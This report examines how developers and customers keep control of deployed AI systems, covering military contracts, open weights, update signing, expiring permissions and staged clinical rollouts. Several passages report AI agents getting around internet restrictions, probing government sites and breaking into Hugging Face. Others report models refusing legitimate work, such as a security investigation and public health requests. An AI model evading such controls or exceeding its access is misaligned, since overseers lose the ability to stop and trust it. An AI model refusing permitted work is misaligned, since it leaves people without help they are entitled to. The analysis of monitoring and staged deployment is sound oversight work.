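An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It contends that the human judgement that matters comes before launch, and adds that Directive 3000.09 prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The argument is strongest for terminal guidance, because a person has seen the target moments before and, without such guidance, a drone that loses contact with its pilot could crash somewhere else.

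A decision to launch becomes less reliable as the situation changes. Suppose a drone loses contact 500 metres from its target and flies at 25 metres a second. It will arrive in 20 seconds, in which time a person can walk about 30 metres. If it searches for half an hour, that person can walk about 2.7 kilometres. In that time soldiers may surrender, an ambulance may arrive, or an enemy vehicle may leave and a civilian one take its place. The operator who approved the launch couldn't have considered any of this, and a weapon without a link can't receive an order to abort.

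Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for national prohibitions and an international treaty, in part because the directive is only a department's policy and doesn't bind, for instance, the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones. A treaty might take years to negotiate, and verifying compliance would be difficult if a software update can turn terminal guidance into independent target selection. Tight limits on operating time and area seem the most useful protection available now because the weapon can enforce them without a link, although they don't help it distinguish soldiers from civilians within the area.

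### Do these methods suit general-purpose models?

A developer can borrow the spacecraft engineers' methods most easily when a conventional program can check the model's output. Software can test a rover's route, which is a list of points, against the rover's known limits, but it can't test a diagnosis the same way because no digital twin of the patient exists. The choice of task may therefore matter more than the choice of model. Claude is a general-purpose model, but JPL gave it one narrow job whose output engineers could examine.

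Fault detection is harder to transfer to language models. Remote Agent could detect a stuck valve because engineers had described how a working valve behaves and the spacecraft had sensors whose readings could be compared with that description. Nobody can write a similar description of every correct answer a language model might give, and no sensor detects that a plausible answer is wrong. The faults that actually occurred in Remote Agent weren't on its developers' list of possible faults, even though its tasks were few and engineers had written all its rules. The list for a model that accepts any text would be much longer and much less complete.

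Simple limits can still catch some faults that nobody foresaw. A rule allowing at most five deletions without approval would have stopped the agent that wiped most of its user's notes, whatever its reason for deleting them. But the rule wouldn't have caught the agent's later wrong answers, which looked normal.

An agent also needs a safe state to stop in. If it halts after moving 400 of a clinic's 1,000 patient records to a new system, staff may find neither system complete. Its designers can avoid this by having it work on a copy of the records and switch the clinic to the new system only when every record has arrived. They have to plan a safe stopping state for each kind of task, since a copy doesn't help with an email already sent or a payment already made.

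For an assistant that only gives advice, the obvious fallback is to decline to answer. This is safe as long as the health worker can manage without the assistant. But the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people may come to depend on a system that was optional at first. A clinic can test its fallback by working without the assistant for a day, preferably while it can still contact the developer.

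## Can the developer still correct or stop the system?

A good fallback limits the harm from a fault, but somebody still has to repair the system or shut it down. The developer can replace the model, which usually takes the longest because it means training and testing a new one. It can change the filters, which are separate programs that screen requests to the model and the model's answers. It can also cut off a single user or shut down the whole system.

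The developer can correct or stop the system only if it controls something the system needs to run, such as the machines, the user's account or a decryption key. The table includes two arrangements that American companies made with the Pentagon in or before 2026.

| Arrangement | Replace the model | Change the filters | Cut off one user | Halt everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
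| Customer's cloud | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company |
| OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's classified cloud | Not stated publicly | Yes | Not stated publicly | By ending the contract |
| Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks | Only by offering a new model, which the Pentagon tests first | No | No | No |
| Air-gapped server or offline device | If the customer installs a new version | If the customer installs a new version | No | Only if its permission to run expires |
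| Downloaded open weights | No | No | No | No |

### A pause at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

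OpenAI would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its testers had attacked the system again. It also abandoned the model from that run, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to need more.

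OpenAI was slow to stop a run even on its own machines. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether they should have stopped it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In August, OpenAI had described a stricter rule that its teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours.

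Stopping a system quickly also depends on monitoring it, which takes computing power that a small offline device may not have to spare. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

### Cloud only

OpenAI kept some of the same powers when it agreed to supply models to the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published on 28 February, describes a cloud-only arrangement for classified work. OpenAI runs the filters and other safeguards and can update them. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the Department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

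OpenAI's three "red lines" rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI refused to put its models on edge devices because somebody might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. It also argues that running the models in the cloud lets it check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines.

OpenAI claims that a cloud-only contract can't permit fully autonomous weapons because they would require edge deployment. This is only partly convincing. A weapon that has to keep working when jammed does need a model on board, but a model in a data centre could control a drone with a good connection. OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters to prevent this, but a request to identify vehicles in a photograph may look the same whether a person or a weapon will act on the answer.

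The developer could also rely on the contract, but the contract is narrower than the red line. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any type of them.

Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI and the Department amended the terms to explicitly ban intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the services. The cloud-only rule and OpenAI's control of the safeguards stayed the same. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to those rules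 shouldn't loosen the contract's limits. This could soon matter because the White House ordered a new version of the weapons directive in June.

### What Anthropic can do to Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the company refused to drop these limits. In early 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits have produced an unusually detailed account of what a developer can do to a model on somebody else's classified network.

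Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A judge in a parallel case found the point undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the details:

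- Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a main contractor. After that, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or read what users ask it.
- The government version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything.
- To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Department test the new model before approving it for use.
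- The usage policy is purely a contract term, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

If the Department broke the policy, Anthropic would have to hear about it from somebody else. Anthropic could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the existing copy would keep working.

### The government's worry

The government feared that a private company might interfere with a military system during a war. In a memorandum on 2 March, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

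Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would also have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander might then have to wait for an answer during an attack, as the robotaxis in San Francisco did. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

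The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the appeal. The government's stronger argument concerned what happens before delivery. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had asked whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them or their updates. In April the court had also noted that the Department relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

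On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court counted training in such restrictions as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive.

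The California judge had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier, under a different statute that covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

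Anthropic and the government can both be right about the technical facts. A developer may have no power over a delivered copy but have already decided, during training, what it will refuse to do. If the copy refuses too much, nobody can fix that remotely. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using a connected service, and Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. An agency with an air-gapped copy might have had to wait for a new model.

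The Department can partly protect itself by testing each new model and keeping the old one if it doesn't like the result. The California judge noted that the government had not explained why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. But tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, as Remote Agent's developers discovered, and a dishonest supplier could choose conditions that testers were unlikely to try. This danger exists with any company's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

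By its own account, OpenAI has more technical power over a running system than Anthropic had, because it can change its filters while the Department is using the model. The Department accepted this in a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". The dispute with Anthropic therefore seems to have been more about permitted uses and trust than about remote access.

### Copies that nobody can recall

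OpenAI's September pause could not have stopped anyone from running its open-weight models. The company can stop a hosted model by no longer processing requests, but it cannot switch off a downloaded one, which runs on the user's machine without contacting OpenAI. If OpenAI deleted the files from its own pages, existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

Fixes don't reach these copies automatically either. Nobody keeps a complete register of downloaded models, so a developer can't contact every user the way a car maker can contact owners about a recall. Many users also alter their copies. The Ugandan clinic's assistant, for example, is a retrained and compressed version of a Qwen model. If Qwen's developer published a corrected model, the team at Soroti University would have to repeat the training, compression and testing, and then someone would have to take the result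 to each clinic.

When only some users install a fix, whether that is good enough depends on who doesn't. Suppose 10,000 people run a model and 95% of them install a new version. If the new version closes a security hole that endangers its users, most of them are now safe. If it instead makes the model refuse to help with cyberattacks, the 500 people who keep the old version may include nearly everyone the change was meant to stop.

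A developer can also cut off a user. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. But this has a similar weakness, because a banned user can move to a model that nobody else controls. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, an opinion article for the security group Cisco Talos, that state-sponsored attackers did this after companies banned them from hosted models. Bianco adds that attackers rarely need to remove an open-weight model's safety training, because they can choose one that seldom refuses.

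### Servers left open

People who run their own models can also lose control of them. Many use Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An owner can open it to other machines, for instance to use the model from a phone, but Ollama doesn't require a password. If the owner accidentally opens it to the internet, anyone who finds the address can use the model.

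Researchers look for exposed Ollama servers by checking internet addresses for Ollama's replies. In 2025, Cisco researchers used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and found more than 1,100 exposed servers. About a fifth had a model ready to answer. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, so a stranger might be able to make them take actions as well as produce text.

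These totals don't show that the problem grew 150-fold, because Cisco's figure came from a brief search, while the larger survey added up everything it saw in almost ten months and could count a home server again each time its address changed. The models' developers can't shut down any of these servers. Only the owner can, and an internet address often doesn't reveal who that is.

### When the maker closes

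A device that depends on its maker's servers can stop working if the maker closes. Embodied, an American company, sold a robot called Moxie for about $800 that used a language model in the cloud to talk with children. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding deal had fallen through. Without the company's servers, the robots could no longer hold a conversation.

Embodied's technical staff then worked on OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run a substitute server on a home computer. But each robot needed a final update from Embodied before it could use OpenMoxie, so a robot that stayed offline until the servers closed would have missed the update. A company that plans for its own closure can send out such an update while it still has staff and money.

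### Keeping some control

A developer can build some control into a system in advance, most commonly through signed updates. The developer calculates the new file's checksum and signs it with a secret key. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, stored on it before delivery, before installing anything. An attacker can calculate a new checksum for an altered file, but can't sign it without the secret key. The device should also reject older versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known weakness.

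Signed updates can be delivered on a thumb drive as well as over the internet. If contact is lost, the device keeps running the version it has, which is a problem only if that version needs fixing. The method works only if the signing key stays secret and nobody has tampered with the program that checks signatures. If the maker closes without passing on its key, nobody else can issue an update. A signature proves only who made the file, so it doesn't protect the Pentagon against a supplier it doesn't trust.

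Hardware attestation lets a developer check a distant machine before trusting it. Microsoft recommends this kind of check before an organisation releases sensitive data, credentials or models to equipment that a customer owns. In a typical design:

1. As the machine starts, it calculates a code for each piece of software before running it, and a protected chip records the codes.
2. The developer's server sends the machine a random number.
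3. The chip signs the codes and the random number with a key that never leaves it. The number proves that the answer is new and not a recording.
4. The server compares the codes with those of approved software. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Attestation is reliable only if nobody can extract the chip's key, which is hard to guarantee when the customer has the machine. Researchers with physical access have broken several protections meant to prevent this. Attestation also shows only which software started, so an approved model that gives dangerous advice will pass. An honest customer can fail the check, too. If a technician replaces a broken part or installs a new driver, the codes used in the check may change, and a clinic that can't reach the developer may have no way to get the new ones approved.

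The machine must renew an expiring authorisation, because its protected hardware decrypts the weights only while a permission signed by the developer is valid. The hardware therefore needs a clock that the owner can't set back.

The hardware can't distinguish a developer's refusal to renew the permission from a connection lost because a storm brought down the phone mast. Suppose a clinic loses its connection 12 times a year, for two days on average, and the chance of an outage ending in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. If the permission lasts L days and renews continuously while the connection works, the chance that an outage outlasts it is e^(−L/2).

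| Length of permission | Longest that a disconnected copy keeps running | Accidental shutdowns at one clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | About 7 a year |
| 3 days | 3 days | 2 or 3 a year |
| 7 days | 7 days | 1 in about 3 years |
| 14 days | 14 days | 1 in about 90 years |

Two weeks looks like a good choice for this clinic, though a developer with 1,000 such clinics would still accidentally shut down the assistants at about 11 of them a year. Real outages would probably be worse, since a flood could cut off a whole district for a month, and every assistant there would stop in the third week. Expiry can limit how long a faulty model stays in use, but somebody on site still needs a stop button, because two weeks is far too long to wait if an agent is deleting records.

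Designers can make accidental expiry less harmful. The system could lose only some functions, so that an agent stops changing records but still looks things up. The developer could also send renewals by another route, such as text message, since a digital signature can be as short as 64 bytes and fit in one message. Or the developer could let a local body, such as a health ministry, renew permissions during an emergency, although the ministry could then also keep running a copy that the developer wants to stop.

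Armed forces have a stronger reason to refuse, because an enemy could jam a weapon's link until its permission expires. None of these methods works on weights that the developer has published without encryption, because a user can run them with software that doesn't check for permission.

### The customer's case against remote control

Customers have good reasons not to want a system that somebody else can change or stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which then tried to use a hosted language model to investigate the attack. The connection worked throughout, but the model refused, apparently because its safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. Bianco reports that Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response.

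Bianco wants security teams to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. He advises them to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work, and to keep another model ready or use one that doesn't refuse. This is sensible advice for a team that can run its own model safely. Hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, but a small hospital that tried the same thing might end up with one of the exposed servers.

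For a government, the objection is also about who has the right to decide. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge summarised the Department's position as that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed that the Department makes military decisions but argued that today's models can't do some tasks reliably. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the government, Thayer (2026) argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

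A developer's remote control over a system makes the customer's supply uncertain, but refusing that control doesn't remove the uncertainty. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. Almost any supplier can stop supplying, and even a customer with a permanent copy of a model needs someone to provide the next one.

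A customer can also lose service because of its own government. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of War, which had built Claude into its operations, got up to six months to remove it. None of these cases involved a remote command from Anthropic.

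Customers and developers can reduce the conflict by dividing the powers between them. The customer could always have the power to stop the system, decide when to install an update and go back to the previous version. The developer could leave copies of the system's weights and its own signing key with a third party, which would release them to customers if the company closed. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, known as escrow, for source code.

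This works when both sides want to fix the same fault, but not when the developer wants to stop something the customer wants to do, because only one of them can have the final say. A developer that may need to stop a customer has to keep the model on its own machines, as OpenAI did, or decide before delivery which uses it can accept even though it won't be able to stop them.

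## How can deployment be widened in stages?

A developer that expects to lose contact with a system can deploy it in stages to gather evidence about the system while the developer can still correct mistakes.

### What defines a stage?

Each stage limits who uses the system, where they use it, and what it may do without human approval. A hospital might begin with two experienced doctors on one ward and let the system suggest diagnoses but not order tests. Each stage also needs a gate, which is the evidence that must exist before the developer loosens a limit. Without gates, the limits would loosen on a schedule regardless of how well the system had worked.

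In a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide the third limit into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as access to a patient database. Permissions are what the system may do with those means, such as reading records but not changing them. Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the task needs an affordance, then granting only the permissions the task requires. Withholding unneeded affordances is especially useful for a distant system, because an agent with no connection to the payment system can't misuse it even if someone on site sets the permissions wrongly.

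It also helps to loosen one limit at a time. If a developer moves a tool from city hospitals to village clinics and in the same week lets it order tests, nobody will know which change caused a rise in errors.

### From silent trial to wide release

In a silent trial, the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. Staff treat patients as usual, and reviewers later compare the system's answers with what was actually wrong with each patient. Bad advice can't hurt anyone, so this is the best time to find gross faults. But the trial can't show how people will react to the advice.

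The next stage is supervised use, in which staff see the system's advice and someone qualified reviews every case before a mistake can do harm. Staff should write down their own judgement before they see the advice, because otherwise nobody can tell what the system changed.

A limited release runs the system at a few sites with their permanent staff, equipment and connections. Reviewers now check only a sample of cases, usually afterwards. If the results remain good, a wider release adds the remaining sites in batches. The checks continue because conditions can still change, and the developer keeps a way to return a site to an earlier stage.

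### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a gate requires a system to make a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and a claim of less than one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean cases. Each error raises the number:

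| Errors found | Cases needed to claim under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A good system can easily fail such a gate. A system with a true error rate of one in 3,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. The developer should therefore decide in advance what happens after an error. If a system with one error can continue to 4,740 cases and pass if it makes no more errors, the chance of passing a system whose true rate is exactly one in 1,000 rises from 5% to about 7.6%. That increase may be acceptable, but if the developer keeps adding cases until the figures look right, the gate no longer reliably limits the chance of passing a bad system.

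The cases must also include enough that the system could get wrong. If 2% of a clinic's patients need to go to hospital urgently, 3,000 patients include only about 60 emergencies. Even if the system catches all 60, it could still miss up to 5% of emergencies in wider use.

Most importantly, the cases must come from conditions like those the system will face next. If a tenth of future patients have a disease that doesn't occur near the trial site, and the system makes a dangerous error on 2% of them, its overall rate of dangerous errors will be at least one in 500. That is twice the limit, however many error-free cases the developer collected at the trial site.

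### An AI safety net in Nairobi

The largest published example of a staged clinical deployment comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which gave the officers feedback from a language model on request. They used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

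*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access. For the others, the program only recorded the alerts it would have shown. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

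During the first month, when Penda offered training but little further encouragement, officers with AI Consult made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how often they left a visit in red compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the silent group. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues.

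This suggests that local support matters a great deal, but the study can't isolate its effect. Penda was also making the software faster and adjusting its alerts during the first month, and the estimates for the two periods overlap. Even so, a developer that installs the same software in a remote clinic without coaching shouldn't assume it will get the later result.

Silent trials also raise an ethical problem. In the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the program had raised several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. Nobody can know whether seeing the alerts would have saved the patient, but anyone planning a silent trial should decide beforehand which warnings are serious enough to show anyway.

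### Who should check the cases?

Before expanding the original AI Consult, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as about 3%.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review in which trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when, judging by the dates, the original version was still in use. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. If the rate had been 7.8% during the audit, the chance of finding none in the audit's 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000. Chance is therefore unlikely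 to explain the difference, and the reviewers' standards or the cases probably differed.

Reviewers who read notes can also reach a different verdict from those who see the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, received the model's feedback and revised the plan. An on-site physician then examined and treated the patient independently, so the feedback didn't affect anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without knowing which was which.

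Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the plans revised with AI. The on-site physicians saw little or no improvement, and the evidence from laboratory tests was mixed. The model led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order extra tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. The deployment might have been widened if the decision had relied on the academic physicians, who judged from records as a distant developer would, but probably not if it had relied on the on-site physicians.

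The study also gives reason to doubt that supervised use reliably filters out bad recommendations. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

Penda's results have the same weakness, because its raters also worked from notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues instead measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds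 of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to those of a clinic working without outside support. It found no serious harm caused by AI Consult. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Its main analysis included 9,347 patients, and detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000. All the clinics were urban and belonged to one well-organised company. These results are good grounds for trying the tool in a few rural clinics, but not for installing it in hundreds.

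### Robotaxi permits in California

California makes robotaxi companies expand in stages by law. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company's cars may drive on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers, with separate requirements for cars that have a safety driver and cars that don't. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out how Waymo's driverless service grew:

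| Area | DMV approval | Commission's approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

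The DMV's latest approval came a month before the San Francisco blackout. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to the expansion, warning that stopped Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The Commission's staff rejected the objection because the DMV is responsible for road safety, and because policy disputes belong in a separate process.

The staff did respond to the problem in May 2026 by asking Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and how it limits operations and informs passengers. The staff found the plan complete and approved the expansion. But a complete plan can still fail in an emergency, and the decision set no target for how quickly Waymo must respond to a stranded car or an ambulance crew.

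California's permits limit where a failure can happen better than they measure readiness for the next city. They also let the state scale back a deployment. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Because the DMV controls access to the roads, it could enforce the suspension without any technical link to the cars.

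### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing access to a model at a much earlier stage, when only OpenAI's own staff could use it and OpenAI monitored their use. The model, which was trained to work alone for very long periods, sometimes persisted in getting around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access because the tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior.

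It then changed several things before letting staff use the model again:

1. It turned the incidents into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

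As a final check, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

Limited access worked as intended here, because a small group encountered the problem while OpenAI could still stop the model. The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or how many later tasks there were, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound. Replaying old failures also tests for those failures, while a persistent model may find new ones. Restoring access didn't mean that all of OpenAI's agents were under control. Also on 20 July, the company found that its agents had probably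 broken into Hugging Face.

The same stages would be much harder to run on a customer's disconnected server. The customer would need enough computing power for the monitor, somebody to answer its alerts, and a way to send failures back so that OpenAI could build tests from them.

### Rules for checks after launch

An update can undermine the evidence that justified widening deployment, because the new version may make errors that the tested one didn't. Repeating every stage for each update would be slow, but skipping them all would make the original test nearly meaningless.

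The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but with such a plan it can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

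For a diagnostic tool, the plan might permit yearly retraining on local cases if the new version still catches at least 99% of emergencies in a fixed set of records. But the plan doesn't ensure that clinics install the update. If ten clinics install the new version and 30 keep the old one, the developer has to count errors separately for each version, so it takes longer to learn how reliable either one is.

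The European Union's AI Act requires checks to continue after launch for systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them safely. They must also have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. Organisations that use one must assign competent people to oversee it and tell the developer about serious incidents. If an organisation can't reach the developer, it takes over the duty of reporting the incident to the authorities.

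The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. Until the duties apply, customers who want such checks may have to write them into their contracts. The Act also doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer could have a monitoring plan and still check too few cases to notice a decline.

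### An invented example with 40 clinics

Suppose a developer wants to put a diagnostic assistant into 40 clinics, 37 of them remote, that each see 100 patients a week. The assistant's worst error would be to miss an emergency, meaning a patient who needs to reach hospital that day. The developer allows at most one missed emergency per 1,000 patients and requires the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. It also allows at most 10% of patients to receive an unnecessary referral, so that a program can't pass by sending everybody to hospital.

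| Stage | Clinics | What the assistant does | Checked cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 3 near the developer, 1 remote | Records its answer; only a possible missed emergency breaks the silence | 1,000 new patients and 300 past emergencies | 5 weeks |
| Supervised use | The same 4 | Shows its answer after the health worker has written one; a doctor reviews every case the same day | 3,000 | 15 weeks |
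| Limited release | 10, including 7 remote | Advises the health worker, who decides; doctors check a random sample | 3,000 | 12 weeks |
| Wider release | 40, added in batches of 10 | The same | 10 a week at each clinic | Continuous |

During the first two stages, each clinic checks 50 patients a week, and visiting doctors examine them in person. Because emergencies are rare, the 300 past emergencies supplement these checks. If the assistant catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, which is fewer than one in 5,000 patients if 2% of patients are emergencies. Old records may be tidier than what a hurried health worker types, so the later stages still need their 3,000 cases. The assistant must miss no emergencies in either of these stages, but if it misses exactly one, the stage can be extended once, to 4,740 cases.

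The assistant's permission to run lasts seven days in the limited release and 14 days in the wider release. If outages follow the pattern assumed earlier for expiring authorisation, the 40 clinics combined would have slightly less than one accidental shutdown every two years. When permission lapses, the assistant stops suggesting diagnoses and shows a fixed list of danger signs that call for referral. The health worker continues with printed guidelines, and every clinic practises this for one day a month.

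The developer fixes the conditions for stepping back before the first patient arrives:

- **One clinic performs badly.** If ten of its last 40 checked answers are wrong, it returns to supervised use. A clinic with 90% accuracy has a 0.5% chance of this in any four weeks, while one that has fallen to 70% has an 80% chance.
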